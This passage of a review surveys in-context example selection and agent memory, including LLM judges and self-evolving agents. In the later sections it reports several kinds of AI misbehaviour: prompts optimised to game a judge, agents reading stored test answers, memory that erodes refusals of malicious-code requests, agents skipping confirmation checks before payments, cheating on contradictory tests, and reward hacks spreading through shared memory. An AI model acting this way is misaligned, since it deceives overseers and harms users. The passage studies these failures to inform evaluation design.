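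Both methods closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best one. For most model sizes, the wording chosen by cross-validation beat the average only about 56% of the time. There was also a 27% chance of losing about 13% in accuracy. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

In the earlier formula for selecting on a weak score, the gain is proportional to r, the correlation between score and true accuracy, so r is also the share of the gap that a selector closes. The result of Perez and colleagues therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4. In the example with 100 sets, the correlation is 0.42 when the test has 50 questions and 0.90 when it has 1,000.

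Later studies got better results, but mostly by changing the conditions. They used dozens or hundreds of labelled questions, chose demonstrations instead of wordings, and often averaged each score over many prompts, so they don't show that five examples are enough.

### Averaging over many prompts

Scoring each example across many sets can reduce the effect of luck without more questions. Chang and Jia tested two such methods, each with a pool of 1,000 examples and 50 practice questions per label. They first ran many random prompts on the practice questions. Their simpler method, CondAcc, scores each example by the average accuracy of the prompts that contained it.

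The other method, Datamodels, also accounts for each example's position and the model's confidence. For each practice question, it fits a linear formula that predicts how strongly the model favours the right label from which examples are in the prompt and where. An example's score is the number of positive weights it receives across all questions and positions. With either method, Chang and Jia kept the 20 highest-scoring examples, balanced by label, and built new prompts by drawing from those 20 at random.

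The table shows average accuracy on five classification tasks, measured on 1,000 separate test questions per task.

| Where the prompt's examples come from | GPT-J | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| Best examples when tested alone | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| Examples from the five best prompts | 69.1 | 66.1 |
| CondAcc | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Datamodels | 72.4 | 69.1 |

On average, prompts built from CondAcc's examples were 7.7 points more accurate than prompts drawn from the whole pool, and those built from Datamodels' examples were 6.3 points more accurate. The worst prompts often improved even more. On film reviews, GPT-J scored 50.8% with the worst of 50 random prompts, no better than guessing, and 68.2% with the worst prompt built from CondAcc's 20 examples. Taking examples from the five best prompts helped less, probably because a prompt can score well through luck or because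 one good example makes up for the others.

CondAcc also worked when nobody had labelled the pool. Chang and Jia paired every input with every possible label and used accuracy on the practice questions to choose which pairs to keep. GPT-J then averaged 71.3%, compared with 65.2% from the correctly labelled pool, even though some of the chosen examples had wrong labels. Measured accuracy reflects an example's effect on the model, so a developer who also cares whether the labels are correct has to check them separately.

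Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, used a close relative of CondAcc. If S is a random set and f(S) its accuracy on 200 practice questions, the influence of example x is

$$I(x)=\operatorname{mean}\{f(S): x\in S\}-\operatorname{mean}\{f(S): x\notin S\}$$

Each example appeared in at least 30 random sets on average. Nguyen and Wong ranked seven selection methods from best (1) to worst (7) across nine tasks and several open models. The influence method had an average rank of 2.96, compared with 3.62 for keeping the best set observed and 4.37 for random choice.

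The differences were smaller than the ranks suggest. With OPT-30B, the printed results average 58.9% for influence, 58.6% for the best set and 57.5% for random examples. The best set still scored lower than random examples on three of the nine tasks, though by less than a point each time.

A smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) drew five groups of 20 examples and added each group to the prompt one example at a time, in 20 random orders. They took the six examples with the highest average accuracy relative to their group. Prompts built from these six gave steadier results than prompts built from random examples, whatever the order, but were less accurate whenever they held more than one example.

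This result comes from one model, Llama2-13B, on one dataset, QNLI, so it doesn't outweigh the other two studies. The scoring may also be flawed, because accuracy generally rose as prompts got longer. An example that happened to come late in most of its 20 orders would get a high average without being any better. The other two studies also balanced the labels, and Schoch and Ji don't describe doing so.

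### Testing whole sets

Averaging assumes that an example is about equally useful whichever other examples appear with it. Testing complete sets avoids that assumption, but each set gets only one score. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) drew 32 random sets of three examples, tested each set on a validation set, and kept the best. Each example was a question the model had already answered correctly, along with the model's own reasoning. The table gives accuracy on separate test questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

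| Google model and benchmark | No examples | Random | Most similar | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.3 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.1 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | 75.1 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 65.8 | 72.1 | – | 72.8 |

Choosing whole sets of examples by testing them gained 3 to 5 points over random choice on BIG-Bench Hard, and it beat choosing by similarity with all three models. On MMLU, where the validation sets were much smaller, it gained only 0.7 points. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, although the tasks also differ.

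A small test works best when the example sets differ widely in accuracy. On one puzzle about who is telling the truth, examples with a clear step-by-step pattern raised accuracy from 55% to 97%, a difference large enough to detect with only 20 questions. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, three well-chosen examples also beat the 80.4% scored by a prompt containing every available example.

Wan and colleagues also compared choosing examples with optimising the instructions. In every comparison, accuracy fell less between validation and test when they had optimised the examples. On MMLU, optimising the instructions raised validation accuracy at least as much as optimising the examples did, but the gain didn't carry over to the test. This may be because an optimiser can write almost anything into an instruction but can only choose examples from a fixed pool.

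Even when the test is large, the set of examples that scores best on it can do worse than the average random set on another model. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) drew five random sets of up to 128 examples, scored each on a small model over the whole training set, and used the best one with larger models. With Llama 3 70B, it averaged 55.6% over nine datasets, against 54.0% for random sets, but it fell below the random average on four of the nine. It also fell below the random average on three of five other models. The largest loss was on Doubao-pro, where it scored 61.7% against 62.8%, and the random sets had a spread of only 0.26 points.

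Luck in the test can't explain this, because the training sets had between 600 and 50,000 questions and most had thousands. More likely, the best set of examples for a model of 3 or 8 billion parameters wasn't the best for a different model. Zhang and colleagues' own selector used the same small models, yet it beat random choice on all five of the other models by 1 to 2 points. It picks examples that would train the small model in the same direction as the full dataset would.

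### A judge that predicts success

Testing sets on the model is slow, and the best set overall may not suit a particular question. Wang and colleagues therefore trained cheap models to predict the result. Their method, DiSP, works as follows:

1. Run the language model on each training question with many random sets, each with one example per label, and record which answers are right.
2. Sort the questions into four levels by how often random sets succeed, from easy to nearly hopeless.
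3. Train a small model to predict a question's level from its text. For each level except the hopeless one, train a judge to predict whether a given set will lead to the right answer.
4. For a new question, draw random sets one at a time and stop at the first one that the judge accepts. If the question looks hopeless, or no set passes within a fixed number of tries, use a random set and attach a warning.

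If a random set of examples succeeds with probability ρ, K independent draws include at least one successful set with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^K. For a question with ρ = 0.2, ten draws are enough 89% of the time, provided the judge picks a successful set whenever there is one.

On five classification datasets, DiSP averaged 77.6% accuracy with Llama 3 8B and 82.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. Random sets averaged 73.3% and 77.8%. The strongest competing method, retrieval by shared words, averaged 74.8% and 80.5%, so DiSP's average gains over it were 2.8 and 2.4 points. The paper's headline gain of "up to 3.4%" matches a single dataset, TREC with Llama. Training took 6.7 minutes on average, compared with 157 minutes for the slowest competing method.

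The evidence for these gains is not very strong. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of about 150 questions, so the average lead would be about four questions per dataset. DiSP also did less well in the tests by Song and colleagues described earlier.

The judge's own mistakes matter most on hard questions. Suppose it accepts 80% of the sets that would work and 10% of those that wouldn't. The chance that an accepted set works is then

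$$\frac{0.8\,\rho}{0.8\,\rho+0.1\,(1-\rho)}$$

This is 89% when half of all random sets work, 67% when a fifth do, and only 14% when one in fifty does. If the search stops at the first acceptable set, the number of tries doesn't make this worse, because the formula doesn't contain K. Keeping the set the judge scores highest out of hundreds would select more strongly for the judge's errors, which is why hedging helps in best-of-n.

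DiSP's warnings were usually right, since 88.3% of the questions that got one were in the hopeless group. But only 2.2% of questions got a warning, while the hopeless group made up about 17% of the test questions on average, so the warnings covered only about an eighth of that group.

The judges were also trained on data from one model, one pool and one way of drawing sets. On MNLI, the hopeless group made up 25.8% of questions with Llama but only 9.9% with Qwen, so a judge trained for one model could be badly wrong about another. Wang and colleagues say that changing the pool or the prompt format typically means collecting new training data.

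### When a language model marks the answers

The tests in this section have so far mostly compared answers with known labels, but developers often use a language model to mark explanations, summaries and other free text, and its preferences then become part of the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the production case in which a system reviewed documents for policy violations and a judge model compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. An automatic optimiser changed the system's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the system any more precise at finding defects.

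More test questions wouldn't have prevented this, because the judge's preference, unlike luck, doesn't average out over a larger test. Held-out questions marked by the same judge would probably have shown a similar gain. Wahi could recognise the failure because there was a separate measure of whether the system found the right defects. A method for selecting demonstrations could fail in the same way by favouring examples written in the judge's preferred style.

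The software around a judge can also distort the score. In another of Wahi's cases, an optimiser deleted the entire scoring guide from a judge's prompt. The judge's output then contained no ratings, so the program silently filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because human ratings tend to be near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

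Judges can also overfit to a small sample. Wahi tuned one until it matched the labels exactly on 80% of 15 code directories, but it matched them on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include the 15, it matched on about 41% of the other 39. The labels may explain part of that drop, because people scored the first 15 and a model scored the rest.

### Held-out data, repeated scoring and a random baseline

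The first safeguard is to measure the winning prompt again on held-out questions. How many questions this takes depends on how often two prompts lead to different results. If they differ on a fifth of questions, a 3-point gain is about twice its standard error with 1,000 questions, but about half with 50.

Many held-out sets are much smaller than that. In Wahi's largest suite, a round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi counts this as evidence that the improvement generalised, but 10.5 points is a difference of two cases. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases.

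Held-out data also loses its value if a developer uses it to choose among finalists, because the winner's curse then applies to that choice too. The system being tested must not have access to the answers either. Some of Wahi's agents found answers stored on disk and scored 100% on a test suite where they scored 68.1% without access to the files.

Scoring each candidate several times averages out variation in the agent and the judge, but the test tasks can still be unrepresentative. When Lumer and colleagues scored every candidate three times on the same 24 tasks, the difference between optimisation runs was 0.018, compared with 0.037 for single scoring. The held-out gain was 0.059, compared with 0.075 for single scoring, though with only two runs per setting, that drop may be chance. If the budget allows either, new questions are usually more useful than repeats. For demonstrations, it also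 helps to test different orders, since a set can score highest because of a lucky order.

The random baseline should be an average over many sets. In the example with 100 sets and 50 questions, the winner is truly 3 points better than the average set, but a single random set would beat it about 22% of the time, even if accuracy were measured without error. Averaging ten random sets reduces the baseline's spread from 3 points to about 1. The search has already drawn plenty of random sets, so the only extra work is running ten of them on the held-out questions.

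## Agents that reuse their own past successes

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many agents keep records of finished tasks and put some of these records in the prompt for the next task as demonstrations. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of record: complete past runs, runs corrected after reflection, and general lessons drawn from many runs.

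A fixed dataset stays the same whatever the selector picks from it. An agent's memory changes with use:

1. A task arrives, and the selector retrieves some past runs.
2. The agent carries out the task with those runs in its prompt.
3. A user, a program or another model rates the result.
4. The system stores the new run, in some designs only if the rating is good.

If q_t is the task at step t, M_t the memory and R the retrieval rule, then

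$$e_t=\mathrm{LLM}\big(q_t,\,R(q_t,M_t)\big),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{(q_t,e_t)\}\ \text{ if run } e_t \text{ passes}$$

The demonstrations the selector chooses influence the run e_t, which then becomes a candidate demonstration for later runs. The selector therefore affects the pool it later chooses from, and one bad run can lead to several more.

This loop uses two proxy scores. The selector usually retrieves runs by their resemblance to the new task, while past ratings determine which runs enter the memory or stay in it. Some systems also weigh a run's age and importance. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated information can still look highly relevant, so selecting by resemblance alone won't filter it out.

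### How closely agents follow stored runs

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. Each started with 100 to 180 stored runs and retrieved one to four similar runs for each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for adding new runs.

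| What the agent adds | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that agree with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The first two agents did worse when they stored every run than when they added nothing to memory, even though storing every run made their memories more than ten times larger. The strict rule in the last row did best on all three tasks, but it stands in for a careful human check, which few working systems have. The differences on network attacks are small enough to be due to chance.

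Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience-following. When a task closely resembles the one in a retrieved run, the agent's output tends to resemble that run's output. They plot running averages of task similarity and output similarity, which rise together as the memory grows. This is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory could produce the same pattern.

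A second experiment, with the driving agent, gives better evidence. It kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. The agent did worse with its own paths from the start, and the gap widened when it stored every run or only those a language model approved. Under the strict rule the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own approved runs than with the correct paths. Perhaps a model learns more easily from its own style of solution, as Llama-3.1-8B seemed to in the geometry experiment.

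The copying formula can show why the rule for adding runs matters so much. Let q now be the share of retrieved runs that are right, with c still the copying rate and a the accuracy without copying. Suppose that copying a right run succeeds with probability s, and copying a wrong one always fails. Accuracy is then

$$p=c\,s\,q+(1-c)\,a$$

In a fixed dataset q is a constant. If the agent stores everything, q drifts towards the agent's own accuracy p, and solving for p gives

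$$p=\frac{(1-c)\,a}{1-c\,s}$$

With invented values of a = 0.6, c = 0.5 and s = 0.9, an agent whose memory holds only correct runs gets 75% right. If it stores every run, accuracy falls to about 55%, which is worse than the 60% it would get without copying. A filter that stores 90% of the right runs and 30% of the wrong ones gives 69%. A larger memory also contains closer matches, which the formula leaves out. This benefit probably explains why the strict rule beat a small fixed memory of correct runs.

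Deleting records can help as well. Xiong and colleagues removed any record that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. With the strict check, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. This average resembles CondAcc, but an agent doesn't retrieve its records at random, so a good record that comes up only for hard tasks will score badly.

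### When a high rating rewards the wrong action

Ratings can also be accurate but measure something other than what the user or business wants. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases for *Your Agent May Misevolve*, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and their feedback, then a new request for which the most successful past action was wrong. In one medical case, reassurance and breathing exercises had received the best feedback, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered them again to a new user who had been shot.

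In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned high ratings, against the interest of the user or the business. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested ever did this.

The researchers designed these histories to point towards the wrong action, so the results show that models can be misled, but not how often this happens in use. The rate also varies between models. In *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six small open models avoided the wrong action in 54 to 73% of cases before any further training, perhaps because weaker models follow their memory less closely.

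Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B to see how such a history might arise, testing the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the rate of unsafe responses jumped. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Judging by the logs, it then appears to have begun associating refunds with good ratings.

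The refund is a likely but unproven cause, because this is one simulated history with a small test at each step. Still, the mechanism is plausible. A refund raises the rating but may not serve the business, much as in causal Goodhart failure, and the stored success makes another refund more likely at the next complaint. Each new refund adds another highly rated example, so the bias can grow even if the retrieval rule never changes.

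As a remedy, the researchers told the agents to treat the memories as "for reference only" and to decide independently. This cut the average rate in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, a reduction of less than a third. The instruction adds almost no overhead, but it leaves the same misleading runs in the memory for the next task.

### Harm that the score doesn't measure

An agent may do what its score rewards and still lose something the score doesn't measure, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix bugs in real software and summarise the strategies that worked. They put those strategies in its prompt, then asked it to write malicious code. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while successful harmful outputs rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When they told the agent to treat the strategies as references, refusals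 rose only to 66.9%.

If all the practice tasks are harmless, the agent has nothing to refuse, so a strategy that weakens refusals loses no points. Accuracy could perfectly match what the developer wants on those tasks, and adding more harmless ones still wouldn't reveal the weaker refusals. The developer would need a separate test with harmful requests.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same effect in seven models that had gathered experience only from harmless tasks. To test whether longer prompts caused the effect, they replaced the experience with ordinary instructions of equal length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that agents carried out.

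| Model | No experience | Retrieved experience | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains very little of the increase. In a further test with GPT-4o, retrieving more entries led to more unsafe behaviour, even though each entry was harmless individually. This is probably because records of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests. A developer who adds safety to the selector's goal still has to decide how much unsafe behaviour and how many unnecessary refusals to accept.

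More recent models have the same weakness. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let agents write notes during small coding chores in which the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. In later simulated high-stakes tasks, such as large payments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in 35 to 81% of episodes with the notes, and in under 1% without them. Giving the agents the original transcripts instead had a smaller effect in most settings, partly because the notes tended to turn a single permission into a general rule.

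In these experiments, the system loaded the notes automatically, so the results show how memory affects behaviour but not how a selector would change it. A similarity score might have left out a note about deleting an old file when the task was a payment, but Liang and colleagues didn't test this. Such a score would be less help in filtering out notes from closely related work. With notes from updating tests that really were out of date, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of a set of coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, up from 29% without notes. Claude Fable 5 was barely affected.

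An agent can also store a trick that exploits the rating itself. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle with a memory that carried over between games and a loophole that revealed the hidden word. Once an agent had used the loophole, it almost always used it again. This may be partly because some runs were prone to cheat from the start. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives clearer evidence that agents can learn a trick from stored records. When one agent's submissions to a flawed test went into a shared memory, other agents picked up the exploit. It spread most readily to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7, and less to Claude Opus 5.

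### Errors that return in new summaries

Complete runs are long, so many systems condense them into rules or lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term "error reproduction" for the way a faulty rule can return after someone deletes it. The rule influences how the agent carries out a task, the system records that run, and a later summary of the run contains the same rule. The paper's direct evidence is an association between faulty earlier summaries and faulty later ones, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

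The proposed remedy stores the runs and their outcomes, but no lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent either uses retrieved runs directly or writes guidance from them and discards it afterwards. In four comparisons, discarding the guidance gave success rates 3 to 28 points higher than storing it.

Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the full method averaged 59.9%. Storing runs averaged 53.5%, storing lessons 49.0%, and storing both 49.3%. An agent without memory averaged about 41%, so even the weaker kinds of memory helped here, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

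The method also has a way to avoid repeating only what has worked so far. It has four ways of using past runs, and for each new task it picks the way m with the highest value of

$$\hat r(m)+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{\max(n_m,1)}}$$

Here r̂(m) is the average reward of m on similar past tasks, N is the number of those tasks, n_m is how many of them used m, and b sets the strength of the second term. That term favours options with few trials, so an option that did badly at first by chance gets tried again. A selector that always chose the highest average might never retry that option and correct its low average.

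Repeatedly rewriting a model's notes can make them worse, even when they are based on correct solutions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory. They gave it correct solutions to those puzzles and had it update its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the puzzles. When it instead summarised all the solutions in one pass, it solved all 19.

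Choosing puzzles because the model had solved them inflates its score without memory, so a larger test is more informative. On 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% over ten runs without memory, 55.1% after one round of memory updates and 38.5% after ten rounds.

They also let agents inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps. The table gives accuracy on puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best during the run | After 400 steps |
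|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The winner's curse inflates the middle column, so comparing the first and last columns is fairer. Two models ended 10 points below where they started, one returned to its starting level, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept a gain of 8 points. Keeping the original runs worked about as well as most methods of condensing them.

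### Consolidation that keeps the gains

Some ways of tidying a memory work. In *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts each practice task eight times, compares the attempts, and writes a lesson that includes the conditions under which it applies. The system then checks the lesson against similar ones in memory and adds or deletes whole entries, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The table shows success on WebArena, a set of web tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

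| Memory method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2 |
| Summarise attempts separately, add every lesson | 61.3 |
| Compare attempts, add every lesson | 70.1 |
| Compare attempts, rewrite lessons repeatedly | 54.6 |
| Compare attempts, add and delete lessons | 72.9 |

In a longer sequence of coding tasks, two established memory methods helped at first but later did worse than using no memory. After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of 50 unseen ones, at least 22 percentage points more than either of those methods. It stored 83 lessons, while they stored 270 and 665.

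Hippo also asks a judge model whether a success came from sound reasoning. WebArena sometimes marks an answer such as "N/A" as correct even when the agent did not finish its search. If such a run enters memory as a success, the agent learns to give up early. Replacing the judge with plain success labels lowered performance on all five websites, by up to 8.5%.

In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) grouped similar lessons and kept one from each group, varying the number of groups to change the size of the memory. With more lessons in memory, the retrieved ones were steadily more similar to the task, but performance was best at an intermediate size and lower with the full memory.

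This experiment comes close to the test for Goodhart's law because it raised the similarity score in steps, and accuracy eventually stopped rising with it. But smaller memories also contained fewer near duplicates, so the lessons retrieved from them were more varied. The decline may therefore come from repetition among the lessons, as with the sets chosen one example at a time, rather than from similarity itself.

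### Whether agents use what they retrieve

All of this assumes that the content of a retrieved record affects what the agent does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. Performance dropped sharply on most tasks when they replaced complete past runs with unrelated ones, but often hardly changed when they replaced condensed lessons with strings of meaningless symbols. The pattern held for several agent designs and for models from 1.7 billion parameters up to commercial systems.

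In one design that stored only lessons, removing them lowered performance, but replacing them with symbols that filled the same space did not. Some of the apparent benefit of experience may come from having a block of text in that position. If the agent ignores the content of the lessons, it matters little which ones are chosen, and a good selector would perform no better than a bad one in a test.

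The finding also matters for interpreting the safety results from harmless tasks. The control with longer instructions removed the experience section, so it rules out length as the cause but not the mere presence of the section. Testing a version with the section filled with symbols would settle whether its presence alone has an effect.

Agents sometimes ignore lessons because the wording is vague, and a specific lesson can make a large difference. In one of Hippo's examples, the agent had to add people to a software project and kept following a link that opened a help page. The stored lesson described the mistake and the right steps. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts without the lesson and succeeded in all eight with it.

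To attribute a gain to memory, an experimenter needs to compare the agent with a matched one whose memory is wiped between tasks, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends. The experimenter also needs to control for extra attempts, because an agent can solve more tasks just by retrying. On four of the WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight tries. Song and colleagues therefore propose that any method of learning from experience should be required to beat simple retries with the same budget and feedback.
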